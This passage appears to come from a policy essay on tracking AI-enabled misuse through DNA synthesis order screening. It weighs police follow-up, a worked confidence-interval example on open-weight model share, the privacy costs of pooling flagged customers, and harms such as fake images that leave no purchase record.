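None of these measures would connect an order to a model unless somebody asked the customer. A supplier following up a flagged order could ask which software the customer used to design the sequence and where it ran. A criminal would probably lie, but honest answers would at least show how common AI tools are among legitimate customers. Police are more likely to get a reliable answer once they have seized the customer's computer.

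Even a few answers could be valuable, because suppliers flag orders without regard to which model the customer used. Users of open and closed models should therefore be about equally likely to be caught, which is not true of developers' threat reports. Suppose police confirm 20 malicious orders over several years and find that 12 of the customers used an open-weight model. The estimated open share would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 36 to 81 per cent. The interval is wide, but the estimate wouldn't need the large correction that threat reports do. The investigation would still introduce some bias, because police can confirm the use of a closed model from its developer's logs but may find no trace of an open model on a wiped laptop.

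### Privacy and the harms that leave no purchase

Many harms involve no suspicious purchase. A person with an ordinary computer can use a downloaded model to make fake nude images of a classmate or write threatening messages, and no supplier, cloud company or bank will have a useful record. A payroll fraudster appears in bank records only when the money moves, and by then the victim has lost it. Gronvall notes that even in biology, people can alter organisms in ways that don't start with synthetic DNA.

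Wider sharing would mostly expose innocent customers. In the example, suppliers that pooled every flag would circulate details of about 10,000 people to find nine. Competitors could also learn what a drug company is developing from its DNA orders. Sharing only refused customers' details would expose far fewer people, but a scientist refused by mistake might then be unable to buy from anyone, so the system would need a quick appeals process. Technology such as SecureDNA, which uses cryptography to check a sequence without the supplier having to disclose it, can help with part of the problem.

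Some of these drawbacks may be worth accepting because screening covers every model, including modified copies that no government has tested and models that have not yet been released. A supplier can also refuse an order before anyone is hurt, which no incident database or forensic laboratory can do. But prevention makes the evidence harder to interpret, because when a supplier refuses to send someone a dangerous sequence, nobody finds out whether that person could have used it or how much the model would have helped.
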